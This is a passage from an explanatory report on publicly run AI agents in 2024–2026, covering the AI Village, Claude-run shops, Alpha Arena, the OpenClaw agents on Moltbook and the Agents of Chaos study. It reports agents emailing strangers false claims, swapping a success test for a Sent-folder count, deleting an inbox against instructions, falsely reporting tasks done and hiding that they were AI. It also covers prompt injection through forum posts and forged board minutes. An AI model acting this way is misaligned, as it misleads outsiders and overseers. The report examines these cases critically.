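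The game also gives a rough idea of how reliable an instruction is as a safeguard. Freysa's rule held in 481 of 482 attempts, but an agent with a large and motivated audience may face that many attempts in an afternoon.

### Three new kinds of harm

Marino and Juels wrote their 2025 paper, revised in 2026, with agents like these in mind. They claim that crypto creates kinds of AI harm that would not arise if agents used ordinary money. Much of their argument is about smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that can hold funds and pay them out automatically when set conditions are met. In most cases nobody, including the person who wrote it, can alter or delete a smart contract once it is on the blockchain.

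They call the first kind of harm "Autonomy", in a special sense. An agent that avoids exchanges and other control points can keep moving money, and nobody can stop it. No authority can undo a transfer or take down a fraudulent contract, which may go on attracting victims long after the agent has stopped. The second is "Anonymity". Blockchain addresses carry no names, so investigators may be unable to trace a harmful scheme to the agent behind it, or even to tell that an agent was involved. The third, "Automaticity", concerns accomplices. Criminals don't usually trust each other, but a contract that pays automatically removes the need for trust, so an agent could use one to offer a reward for a stolen password or an assassination.

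The theft from aixbt fits the first category well, at least the part about irreversible transfers. Truth Terminal fits it only loosely. Marino and Juels list "pump and dump" schemes, in which promoters talk up a token and then sell, among the harms that would be hard to stop. The GOAT episode affected late buyers similarly, but there is no evidence that Ayrey or the bot planned such a scheme, and Ayrey could have switched the bot off at any time.

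None of these agents supports the worry about anonymity. They were among the most conspicuous accounts in crypto, and an agent that depends on attention can hardly be anonymous. But some of the people around them were. The creator of GOAT was known only by a string of characters, and nobody publicly identified the thief who robbed aixbt.

Freysa is a harmless example of automaticity. Nearly 200 people put money into a contest run by strangers, presumably in part because they expected the software to pay the winner. The same expectation could attract people to a harmful project, though no public agent from this period is known to have used it that way.

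Marino and Juels consider the objection that these are familiar blockchain harms, now caused by agents. They reply that agents can operate at a larger scale, make mistakes, and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. For the agents of 2024 and 2025, the objection looks stronger than the reply. People had already been promoting worthless tokens and emptying each other's wallets for years, and in each case involving these agents, a person either started the harmful step or could have prevented it. More capable agents could change this, since Marino and Juels's argument is mainly about agents that act without such a person.

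The paper's proposed safeguards include limits on what an agent can spend, wallets that need a second signature from a human, off switches for smart contracts, and human approval of unusual payments. Some of these safeguards have since reached ordinary customers. *Coinbase Says Let the AI Agents Trade Fartcoin* (Torpey, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Coinbase began letting users connect an AI agent to their accounts, where it can trade and pay within limits they choose. Caps on spending and trade size were planned but not yet available at launch. A cap or a second signature would probably have saved most of aixbt's $100,000, but neither would have made much difference to Truth Terminal, which moved the price of GOAT by posting about it, without needing a wallet.

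## Public experiments by research groups and companies (2025)

The developers of the crypto agents stood to earn money whenever people talked about the agents. In 2025 some research groups and companies also ran agents in public, but said they wanted to learn how agents behave. They usually published more than the crypto developers did about what their agents did, which makes it easier to check whether a person or an agent made each decision.

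### AI Village

The longest-running of these projects is AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started on 1 April 2025. In *Season 1 Recap*, Tekofsky credits the idea to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming everything they did. Sage began with four agents that ran for about two hours a day.

The agents held most of the five grants. Each had its own computer with internet access, could install any program, and had a Google account with email. Some also opened accounts on Twitter and Substack. The goals were open-ended, and nobody approved individual actions. Money was the weakest grant. Sage's descriptions of the setup mention no budget, and Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* lists a budget among the things that one early agent, OpenAI's o3, hallucinated having.

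The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work, setting up a donation page, posting on Twitter and sending a press release. Another agent tried to build a reputation on Reddit, which suspended it for being a bot. After 30 days the agents had raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* reports that this came to about $8 for each hour an agent worked, and that human moderators steered the agents away from dead ends.

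Viewers could also talk to the agents in a group chat. Some helped the agents, while others got them to watch cat videos or try to set up an OnlyFans page. Sage closed the chat after a few months because newer models no longer needed the help and Sage wanted to see what they would do alone.

In spring 2026, Sage repeated the fundraiser with much more capable agents, but they raised only $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) thinks the main reason was that fewer people were excited to follow along, since viewers had been the main source of donations the year before. The $2,000 raised the first time therefore reflected the audience's size at least as much as the agents' skill.

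By mid-2026 the project cost around $10,000 a month, far more than the agents ever raised. Sage itself benefits from attention mainly through funding. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, a supporter announced a $100,000 donation and guessed that AI safety funders should give the project about $4 million a year. Sage therefore has a reason to keep its agents interesting. But closing the chat gave the agents more independence and the audience less involvement, which is hard to explain as a bid for attention.

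### Three hundred emails

In the autumn of 2025, Sage told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could, and later to create a popular daily puzzle game. For the poverty goal, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits. They promoted the website and the game by email. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

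The worst claims began after the charity Heifer International turned the agents down in two separate replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this was "social proof". The others repeated this, and within a few dozen emails the agents were claiming that Heifer had adopted the tool. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, quotes a claim that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. For the puzzle game, the agents invented player numbers, testimonials and teachers who used it in class. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, sent only seven emails, all truthful.

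Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie behind these emails, but a wider review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning found 64 cases in which an agent wrote that it would make something up and then did so. A charity that received a false claim about Heifer was misled whether or not the agent intended to lie.

Sage published these findings on 21 November, introducing the examples as "hilarious". It didn't tell the agents to stop writing to strangers until more than a month later.

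### The email to Rob Pike

On 22 December Sage gave ten agents the new goal of doing "random acts of kindness". According to the kickoff message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents were to do as many acts as possible by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

The agents soon replaced this test with an easier one, which was whether an email appeared in their own Sent folder. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts. According to AI Digest's summary, which Claude wrote and which may contain errors, they had received one clearly positive response, from a chair-caning business in Canada.

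One of the Christmas emails went to Rob Pike, the designer of the 1984 prank program Mark V. Shaney. The programmer Simon Willison downloaded the data behind the project's public replay page and used an AI coding agent to find out what had happened. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, gives the sequence, in Universal Time:

1. By 18:37, Claude Opus 4.5 had found Pike's address. GitHub can hide a programmer's email, but adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change reveals it. The agent used this trick on a change to Go, a programming language that Pike co-created.
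2. By 18:39, it had typed a subject line that thanked Pike for "Decades of Unix Innovation".
3. By 18:42, it had typed six paragraphs of praise.
4. By 18:43, it had clicked "Send" and checked that the number of emails in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59.

The agent's working session ended after each of the first three steps, and the agent resumed from its notes. It had already emailed Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who also created well-known programming languages, and was considering Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds and Ken Thompson for its next message. On the same day, Claude Haiku wrote to the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton.

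Pike responded on social media with a stream of obscenities and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Van Rossum replied to the agent, "Stop." Another programmer, Dan Abramov, asked it to tell the whole village that spamming people was not a kindness. The email to Pike included a notice that conversations with the agent are public by default, so anyone who wrote back to complain would probably become part of what the audience watched.

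These logs show who decided what much more clearly than any available evidence does for Truth Terminal. Sage picked the goal, asked for many acts, supplied the email account and chose not to review what the agents sent, but no person picked Pike or wrote the message.

### Willison's objection and Sage's reply

Willison objected to letting the agents send emails "without any human review" to people who had nothing to do with the experiment. He expected the agents to make mistakes and didn't mind that, but he thought a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He also disliked the sender's name, "Claude Opus 4.5", because some people blamed Anthropic, which had not run the experiment.

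Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied that Sage wanted to know how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organizing an event, and that the agents need real accounts to do this. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that Sage should have acted when the agents began writing to charities.

Binksmith is probably right about the time. If each of the 157 acts had taken somebody a minute, the total would be under three hours. But his reply only explains why the agents needed accounts. It doesn't explain why nobody could read their messages before they were sent. Sage could have learned almost as much by stopping the emails, since the logs would still have recorded whom the agents chose and what they wrote. It would have lost only the reactions of people who had never agreed to take part.

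On 26 December Sage told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and later that day extended the ban to comments and code contributions on GitHub. Willison at first thought disabling the email accounts would be better. He then realized that an agent with a whole computer could sign up for another account, so Sage needed an instruction in any case.

Sage has since gone further. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent must now submit the recipient and content of any message to a stranger, and a person at Sage approves it only if it would provide "substantial value" to the recipient. Agents can still reply to people who wrote to them first and contact other AIs freely. This is close to what Willison had asked for. Sage had known about the 300 emails for weeks, but public attention led it to restore human review only after an email angered a famous recipient.

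The new restrictions may have reduced the donations the agents raised in 2026. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026), a post by one of the agents, mentions a strict rule against unsolicited outreach. But Kozobarich observed that even within the rules, the agents put more effort into proving that their campaign was genuine than into reaching donors. They mostly promoted it to other AIs. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

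### Shops run by Claude

Anthropic ran a more contained experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In early 2025 they had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, all of them Anthropic employees. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers it wrote to.

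Claudius lost money, largely by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid and by letting customers talk it into discounts. At the end of March, it began to write as if it were human. It promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its confusion only puzzled some colleagues, but it could have alarmed outsiders if Claudius had been able to send real emails.

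A second phase, with newer models and better tools, largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) notes that Claudius still could not make payments itself, so that it would always check with a person before buying anything. By then the staff had tired of trying to trick it, and Anthropic offered the experiment to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom.

Joanna Stern's article, which To Vima republished, describes three weeks in which nearly 70 journalists tried to get things for free. One persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine. Claudius gave away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red. A newer version had an AI "CEO" supervising it, but both agents accepted forged board minutes and made everything free again. Stern considered the experiment a complete disaster,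 while Anthropic's Logan Graham saw a list of things to fix. The journalists had agreed to take part, and Anthropic got a useful test and an entertaining article in a national newspaper.

The shops then became bigger. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that after six months the machine was doing so well that "it started to become a bit boring". Researchers learn little from a test that produces no surprises, and it also makes a dull story. Both are reasons to give the agent more to do, and it's difficult to tell how much each contributed to the expansion.

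In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the shop's AI agent received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. The agent, Luna (unrelated to the virtual pop singer), hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, on daily.dev, reports that Luna sometimes chose not to tell job applicants it was an AI when it judged that doing so would put them off.

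In August, news outlets ran headlines saying Luna had fired a human. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. But *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna only recommended the dismissal, which people then reviewed and carried out. The headlines overstated Luna's autonomy, and the more accurate story would have attracted fewer readers. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) finds no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs, and acknowledges that covering it helped the company.

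Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) enjoyed such anecdotes but objected to others. Mona applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the application for revision. It also sent suppliers repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its mistakes. Willison thought this was worse than the email to Pike. Pike could have deleted the email, but a supplier or an official has to deal with an order or an application. Mona's mistakes caused external harm, though on a small scale.

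Neither business has done well. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report that Andon Market had no customers and was losing money fast. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. Andon Labs bears these losses, but it can probably treat them partly as a cost of research and publicity, especially since the businesses may help advertise the platform it has announced it is opening up.

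### Alpha Arena

The company Nof1 also gave its agents real money but let them do much less with it. In its Alpha Arena contest, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six language models each traded $10,000 on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* asks whether a model can trade systematically "with minimal guidance" and promises "zero human intervention". Spectators could follow the wallets and results live.

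ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together the models lost about $17,700 of the original $60,000. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* gives slightly different figures for the four models that lost money, which imply a total loss of about $16,800. Nof1 blamed trading fees for much of the loss in early runs, because the models traded too often for small gains. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38.

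Like Freysa, these agents could at most lose the money they controlled. Nof1 had supplied that money, and the agents had no email accounts to misuse. Spectators could have lost their own money only by choosing to copy the trades.

Alpha Arena is weaker evidence about the models, because a single run of just over two weeks can't separate skill from luck. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a later test with ordinary currencies. Qwen again came first, gaining 9.9%, but DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena, lost 15.1%.

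### Research or stunt

Research might differ from a stunt in having a question fixed in advance, published logs, the consent of those involved, and a limit on who bears the loss.

| | Question | Public record | Consent | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, 2025 | Broad | Detailed logs | Not from email recipients | Sage's money, strangers' time |
| Project Vend | Broad | Reports and selected messages | Staff and journalists | The project's money |
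| Andon Market and the café | Broad | Selected stories | Not from suppliers, officials or some applicants | Andon Labs' money, outsiders' time |
| Alpha Arena | Narrow | Wallets and results | Little needed | Nof1's money |

If the question is "what will agents do?", any result is a finding, even a fiasco, whereas an operator who asks a narrower question may have to report that the experiment answered it badly. Asking the open question therefore reduces *L* in the operator's choice between *A* and *L*. A blunder that would embarrass an ordinary shopkeeper gives a research group something to publish, so the group has some of an entertainer's incentive to leave room for surprises. Tekofsky describes the events of AI Village as "existence proofs", which show that a behavior can occur but not how often or why.

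Logs let outsiders check an operator's account. Willison could reconstruct the Pike email without asking Sage for anything, and Sage has since released more than a year of transcripts to researchers. Andon Market is harder to check. When someone asked for logs that separated Luna's decisions from those of humans, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice, described the dozens of decisions the agent makes each day and said that most happen without human input, which readers have to take on trust.

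Good logs don't help the people who appear in them, however. AI Village kept the best public record of any of these projects while its agents were spamming strangers. The Wall Street Journal's vending machine experiment left the public with little more than a funny article, but it bothered nobody who hadn't signed up for it.

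## OpenClaw and Moltbook, the agents with a watching crowd (early 2026)

A few developers, companies and research groups ran the public agents of 2025. In January 2026 a free program called OpenClaw let anyone with a spare computer run an agent. Thousands of people soon connected theirs to Moltbook, a forum where only agents can post but people can watch, so the operators and the audience were now often the same people.

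### How OpenClaw works

The developer Peter Steinberger released the program as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic objected that the first name was too close to Claude, and then renamed it OpenClaw. By 30 January it was two months old and had more than 114,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, according to *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026).

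OpenClaw runs on its user's own machine. Software called the gateway connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging apps, a memory, a timer and the computer's files. The user messages the agent on an app such as Discord or Signal, and the agent can edit files, run commands and use any account the user has connected.

Plain-text files give each agent its character. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes how the gateway adds these files to the model's input at every turn. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's identity and how it should behave, while others hold its operating instructions and notes about its user. The agent can edit all of them, so something it reads today may still affect its behavior next week.

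Users extend an agent with skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. One skill lets an agent operate an Android phone. People shared thousands of skills on a public site, and Willison warns that a malicious one can steal its user's crypto.

The heartbeat lets the agent act without a message from anyone. By default, the gateway wakes it every 30 minutes and prompts it to work through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent writes a fixed reply, which the gateway discards. Otherwise, the agent might answer an email or run a script.

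A typical user therefore gave the agent access to tools and accounts, and that access was often very broad. By default, an agent on a personal computer can reach every file, password and service. The heartbeat also let it do some things without review, at least while the user was asleep or at work. Users probably gave agents money less often, though an agent might still be able to spend some using saved passwords. The goals ranged from narrow errands to general instructions to be useful. One user's agent negotiated with several car dealers by email.

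Many users understood the danger. Willison describes people who bought a separate Mac Mini for OpenClaw so that it couldn't destroy their main computer, and then connected it to their private email.

### A forum for agents

Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, wanted his agent to do more than answer email. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that he named it Clawd Clawderberg, after Mark Zuckerberg, and used it to build Moltbook, a Reddit-like site, in late January.

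To sign an agent up, a user sends it a link to Moltbook's skill file. The agent follows the file's instructions to register an account and sends back a link to claim it. The user then proves ownership by posting on X. The skill also adds an instruction to the agent's heartbeat checklist to fetch a file from Moltbook every four hours or more and follow whatever it says. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a later investigation, found a recommended interval of 30 minutes. The fetched file suggested that agents browse whenever they felt like it and post when they had something to share.

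Joining therefore meant giving an agent more autonomy. A formerly private assistant now had a public account and an open-ended goal, and it could post without anyone's approval.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, counted one post on Moltbook on 27 January, 44 on 28 January, about 400 on 29 January and about 7,400 on 30 January, when the site gained widespread attention. Almost all of the site's first 4,532 communities, known as "submolts", date from 30 January.

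The site's own figures were much larger. It displayed 32,912 agents on 30 January and 1.5 million a few days later. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of more than 2.6 million by 12 February. But these figures counted registrations, which were free. Gal Nagli, of the security company Wiz, told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts (*Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, 2026). Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database.

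Only thousands of agents were active on Moltbook, though it appeared to have millions. Holtz found that 6,159 agents had posted or commented in the first three and a half days. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, followed the 100 largest submolts for 23 days and found that the number of active agents peaked at 12,029 on 31 January.

### From screenshots to sign-ups

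Moltbook required every owner to post on X to claim an agent, which generated publicity, but screenshots of the forum probably generated more. Agents appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, and one complained that "the humans are screenshotting us". Some people who saw screenshots of such posts sent their own agents to the forum, which produced more posts to share. Elon Musk called Moltbook the "very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, though he later described it as a "dumpster fire".

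The timing fits this loop, but attention and activity rose on the same day, so daily counts can't show how much each drove the other. As for motives, the blogger Scott Alexander observed in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* that many people were sending their agents to Moltbook "for the lolz".

OpenClaw was already extremely popular by the day Moltbook became famous, so the forum's audience can't explain why people first installed the program. Willison's simpler explanation is that an unrestricted assistant is useful. He predicted that people would take bigger and bigger risks until something terrible happened. The audience more plausibly explains why people then let an assistant with access to their private data read and write on a public forum.

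Few owners can have gained much from joining Moltbook. Li and colleagues cite a finding that a tenth of the posts received almost 97% of the upvotes. But joining took only one message to the agent and a post on X, so curiosity or a small chance of owning the next famous agent could be reason enough.

### Who was really writing

Many of the most popular posts about Moltbook on X were fake. Platformer lists one in which an agent seemed to reveal its owner's credit card details, and another showing a test meant to keep humans out by requiring 10,000 clicks in under a second. Several posts that portrayed agents as wanting to talk privately appear to have promoted commercial services. The screenshots that Karpathy quoted were also fake. Faking a screenshot is an easy way to overstate agents' autonomy because it doesn't require an agent.

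Posts that really appeared on the forum could also have been written by people. Zenity Labs found that an owner could dictate the exact wording of a post, and the agent would publish it. But when Alexander asked his own agent to take part, its comments were much like the others. He also noted that comments arrived too quickly for people to have written all of them. He guessed that owners' instructions varied widely, from "post about whatever you want" to the full text of a post.

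In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to measure human influence from when accounts posted. An agent that acts only on its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may prompt an agent at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap to get the coefficient of variation. Four gaps of 4 hours score 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, score about 1.3. Li treats accounts that score below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

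The paper exists in two versions, dated five days apart:

| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Posts needed to classify an account | 3 | 5 |
| Accounts classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the change to a longer observation period and to leaving comments out of the timing. As supporting evidence, Li had reported in the first version that irregular accounts were somewhat more likely to have owners with no followers on X and to post promotional material. In the second version, neither the owners' profiles nor the content was significantly associated with timing.

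A deeper problem with the method is that an agent can post irregularly without any prompting. Suppose it wakes every four hours and, following Moltbook's advice, posts only when it has something to share. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, its score tends towards √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time would score about 0.7, which Li's method classifies as unclear.

Moltbook also went offline for about 44 hours, until 3 February, because of a security failure. An agent with nine gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would have an average gap of 8 hours and a standard deviation of 12 hours, so it would score 1.5 and count as human-influenced. Li doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap when describing the calculation. If it stayed in, some of the 54.8% were probably autonomous agents that the shutdown had interrupted.

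Timing doesn't prove autonomy either, since an operator can schedule posts. Li's "autonomous" accounts made a median of 11.3 posts a day, almost twice the six that a four-hour heartbeat would produce at one post each time.

Li relies mainly on the restart to validate the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. This suggests that attentive owners came back first, but it doesn't suggest that they wrote the posts. The paper also attributes a burst of regular posting after the restart to agents that needed no manual reconnection, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument.

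Li then traced six themes that had made headlines and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and crypto promotion all began with irregular accounts. Li also considers hostility to humans mostly human-driven, because its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after the restart. The phrase "my human", which many agents used for their owners, appeared in Moltbook's suggestions for what to post. The evidence for alleged secret languages was mixed.

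The origin of Crustafarianism remains disputed. Li thinks the founding post's absurd humor suggests that a human wrote it, but language models can produce absurd humor too. The agent's owner claims that the agent started the religion's submolt "while I slept".

Li's percentages are therefore too uncertain to show how much of Moltbook was autonomous. Even so, people were probably behind much of what went viral, because several famous examples were fake and anyone could dictate a post. Operators also influenced agents they never prompted. Dube and colleagues inspected OpenClaw's code and concluded that an agent's output depends mainly on its identity files, its instructions and the other text in the model's input at that moment.

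There was little conversation, whoever was writing. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and that 34.1% of all messages were exact duplicates. Seven templates accounted for 16.1% of messages. The first comment on a post typically arrived within 24 seconds, which suggests that software wrote it. A few days later, four accounts flooded the site with more than 118,000 comments in one day. Their comments on the same post were typically 12 seconds apart, so Li suspects that one operator controlled all four.

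### Strangers' posts and exposed passwords

Agents on Moltbook regularly read text from strangers while they had access to their owners' files and accounts. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. OpenClaw's memory adds to the risk, because an agent may save a malicious instruction and act on it later.

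To test whether agents would act on posts, Zenity Labs published some that linked to a harmless web page. In less than a week, the page received visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. The researchers had to work around limits on posting and used several accounts, some of which upvoted the posts. The addresses aren't an exact count of agents, but the test showed that many agents would follow a stranger's link, and a criminal could have asked them to do something much worse. The agents' owners had not agreed to take part.

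An attacker could also have targeted the forum itself. Willison pointed out that agents were fetching instructions from Moltbook every few hours, so its owner, or anyone who broke in, could direct all of them at once. Within days, Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, exposing 1.5 million agent login keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, some of which contained passwords for OpenAI's paid service. Nagli, a Wiz researcher, could pose as any agent and edit any post. He then helped Moltbook close the hole.

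People promoting tokens quickly took advantage of the crowd. Holtz counted more than 2,000 copies of one advertisement for a Trump-themed memecoin in the first few days, and Li mentions another memecoin that rose 1,800% during the excitement. Promotional posts grew from 20% of posts before the shutdown to 28% just after it. When Zenity Labs investigated, crypto spam was appearing every few seconds and burying ordinary posts in less than a minute, which made the forum less interesting to watch.

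Most of this damage affected people who had connected an agent or bought a token. The clearest case of an OpenClaw agent harming an outsider happened off the forum in February, when an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a programmer.

### Diamandis's assistant and Yue's inbox

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote an enthusiastic viral essay about Skippy, his always-on agent. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes his description of waking up to find that Skippy "has done eight hours of work while you slept". The agent had organized files, drafted project plans and booked travel. When his Mac Mini went offline for six hours, Diamandis felt as if his best friend had disappeared.

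On 23 February, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, wrote that OpenClaw had deleted her entire inbox, although she had told it to check with her before acting. She described running to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb" and called the episode a rookie mistake. The same setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in the real one the agent lost her original instruction.

Yue had tried to keep human review, but her safeguard was an instruction in the model's input, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Read-only access to her email would have protected her messages even after the agent lost the instruction.

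Both accounts can be accurate. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors are independent, it completes all 20 correctly only about 36% of the time. That rate may be tolerable for a draft or a reading list, because the user can discard a bad result in the morning, but it isn't tolerable for deleting emails.

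Neither story shows how often such agents succeed, since people tend to share triumphs and disasters rather than mediocre results. Yue's audience arrived only after the damage, so it can't have caused the failure. At most, enthusiastic accounts like Diamandis's might have persuaded other people to give their own agents similar access.

### Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues ran similar agents without a crowd. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks on private Discord servers trying to make OpenClaw agents fail. Two of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, an open model. Each had an email account and an isolated virtual computer, where it could run any command and edit its own instructions. Each also had an owner, but other researchers could message it.

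The paper describes eleven failures. In one, a researcher who wasn't the owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so after asking the researcher for confirmation, it wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner, who told the researcher "You broke my toy," could still see the message on the email provider's website.

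In another case, a researcher claimed to be in a hurry, and Ash handed over a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that were unrelated to the researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger its owner's Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. A researcher told two agents to answer each other, and they kept replying for about an hour. Some agents also set up background tasks with no end point and reported that the job was finished.

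These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and had ignored OpenClaw's security advice that the program isn't meant for several users and that strangers shouldn't have direct access to an agent.

The study helps separate the effects of access from the effects of an audience. The researchers' agents had powerful tools and received messages from people other than their owners, but no public crowd was watching and nobody was selling a token. The agents still leaked private data and destroyed part of their own setup, so an audience is not necessary for this kind of failure. An audience could still make such failures more common, either by persuading more people to give agents this access or by bringing more strangers who want to manipulate them. The separation isn't perfect, since a striking failure also makes a paper more interesting. Also,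 when Ash's owner asked it to post about its day, it published its version of the email incident on Moltbook.

The agents also showed surprisingly little initiative. They had heartbeats and could schedule their own tasks, but they rarely used either to pursue a goal. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. This makes it less likely that many similar agents were spontaneously founding religions on Moltbook in the same month, though agents may show more initiative on a forum where they are told to post.

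### Later in 2026

Attention greatly benefited OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger. By October he was working at OpenAI, where he claimed to have used $10 million worth of tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) in a month, according to Cawley (2026), in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*. His program was also clearly useful, so publicity can't be the only reason he got the job.

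OpenClaw gradually became more like ordinary business software, although some companies had restricted its use. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports changes to its installation, memory, skills and security. In September the software company Red Hat began sponsoring the OpenClaw Foundation. Watt (2026), in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*, presents the sponsorship as a way to improve the governance and security of agents that businesses use.

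Dube and colleagues found that daily posts on Moltbook peaked at 44,566 on 7 February and then fell sharply. But the forum had attracted many more agents by the autumn. The October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Meta also appears to have taken over the forum. In October, ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026) described a new rival that advertised itself as an improvement on "Moltbook (Meta)".

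## The agent that published an attack on a programmer (February 2026)

On 11 February 2026, four days after Moltbook's busiest day, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who had turned down its code. Shambaugh had not agreed to take part in an experiment. He volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. People download it about 130 million times a month.

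### From a closed request to an article

Shambaugh had found a way to make a small part of matplotlib faster. He posted the problem on GitHub, with a solution and timings, as a practice task for new programmers. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts on his blog, that writing up the task took longer than making the change himself would have.

The agent took the task. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), its own account of the dispute, describes replacing one function with a faster equivalent in three files, which cut the operation's time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The agent then opened a pull request, which asks a project to accept new code. Shambaugh closed it because the task was meant for human beginners and matplotlib wants any new code to involve a person who understands the change.

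The agent then did the following, mostly with GitHub's command-line tool:

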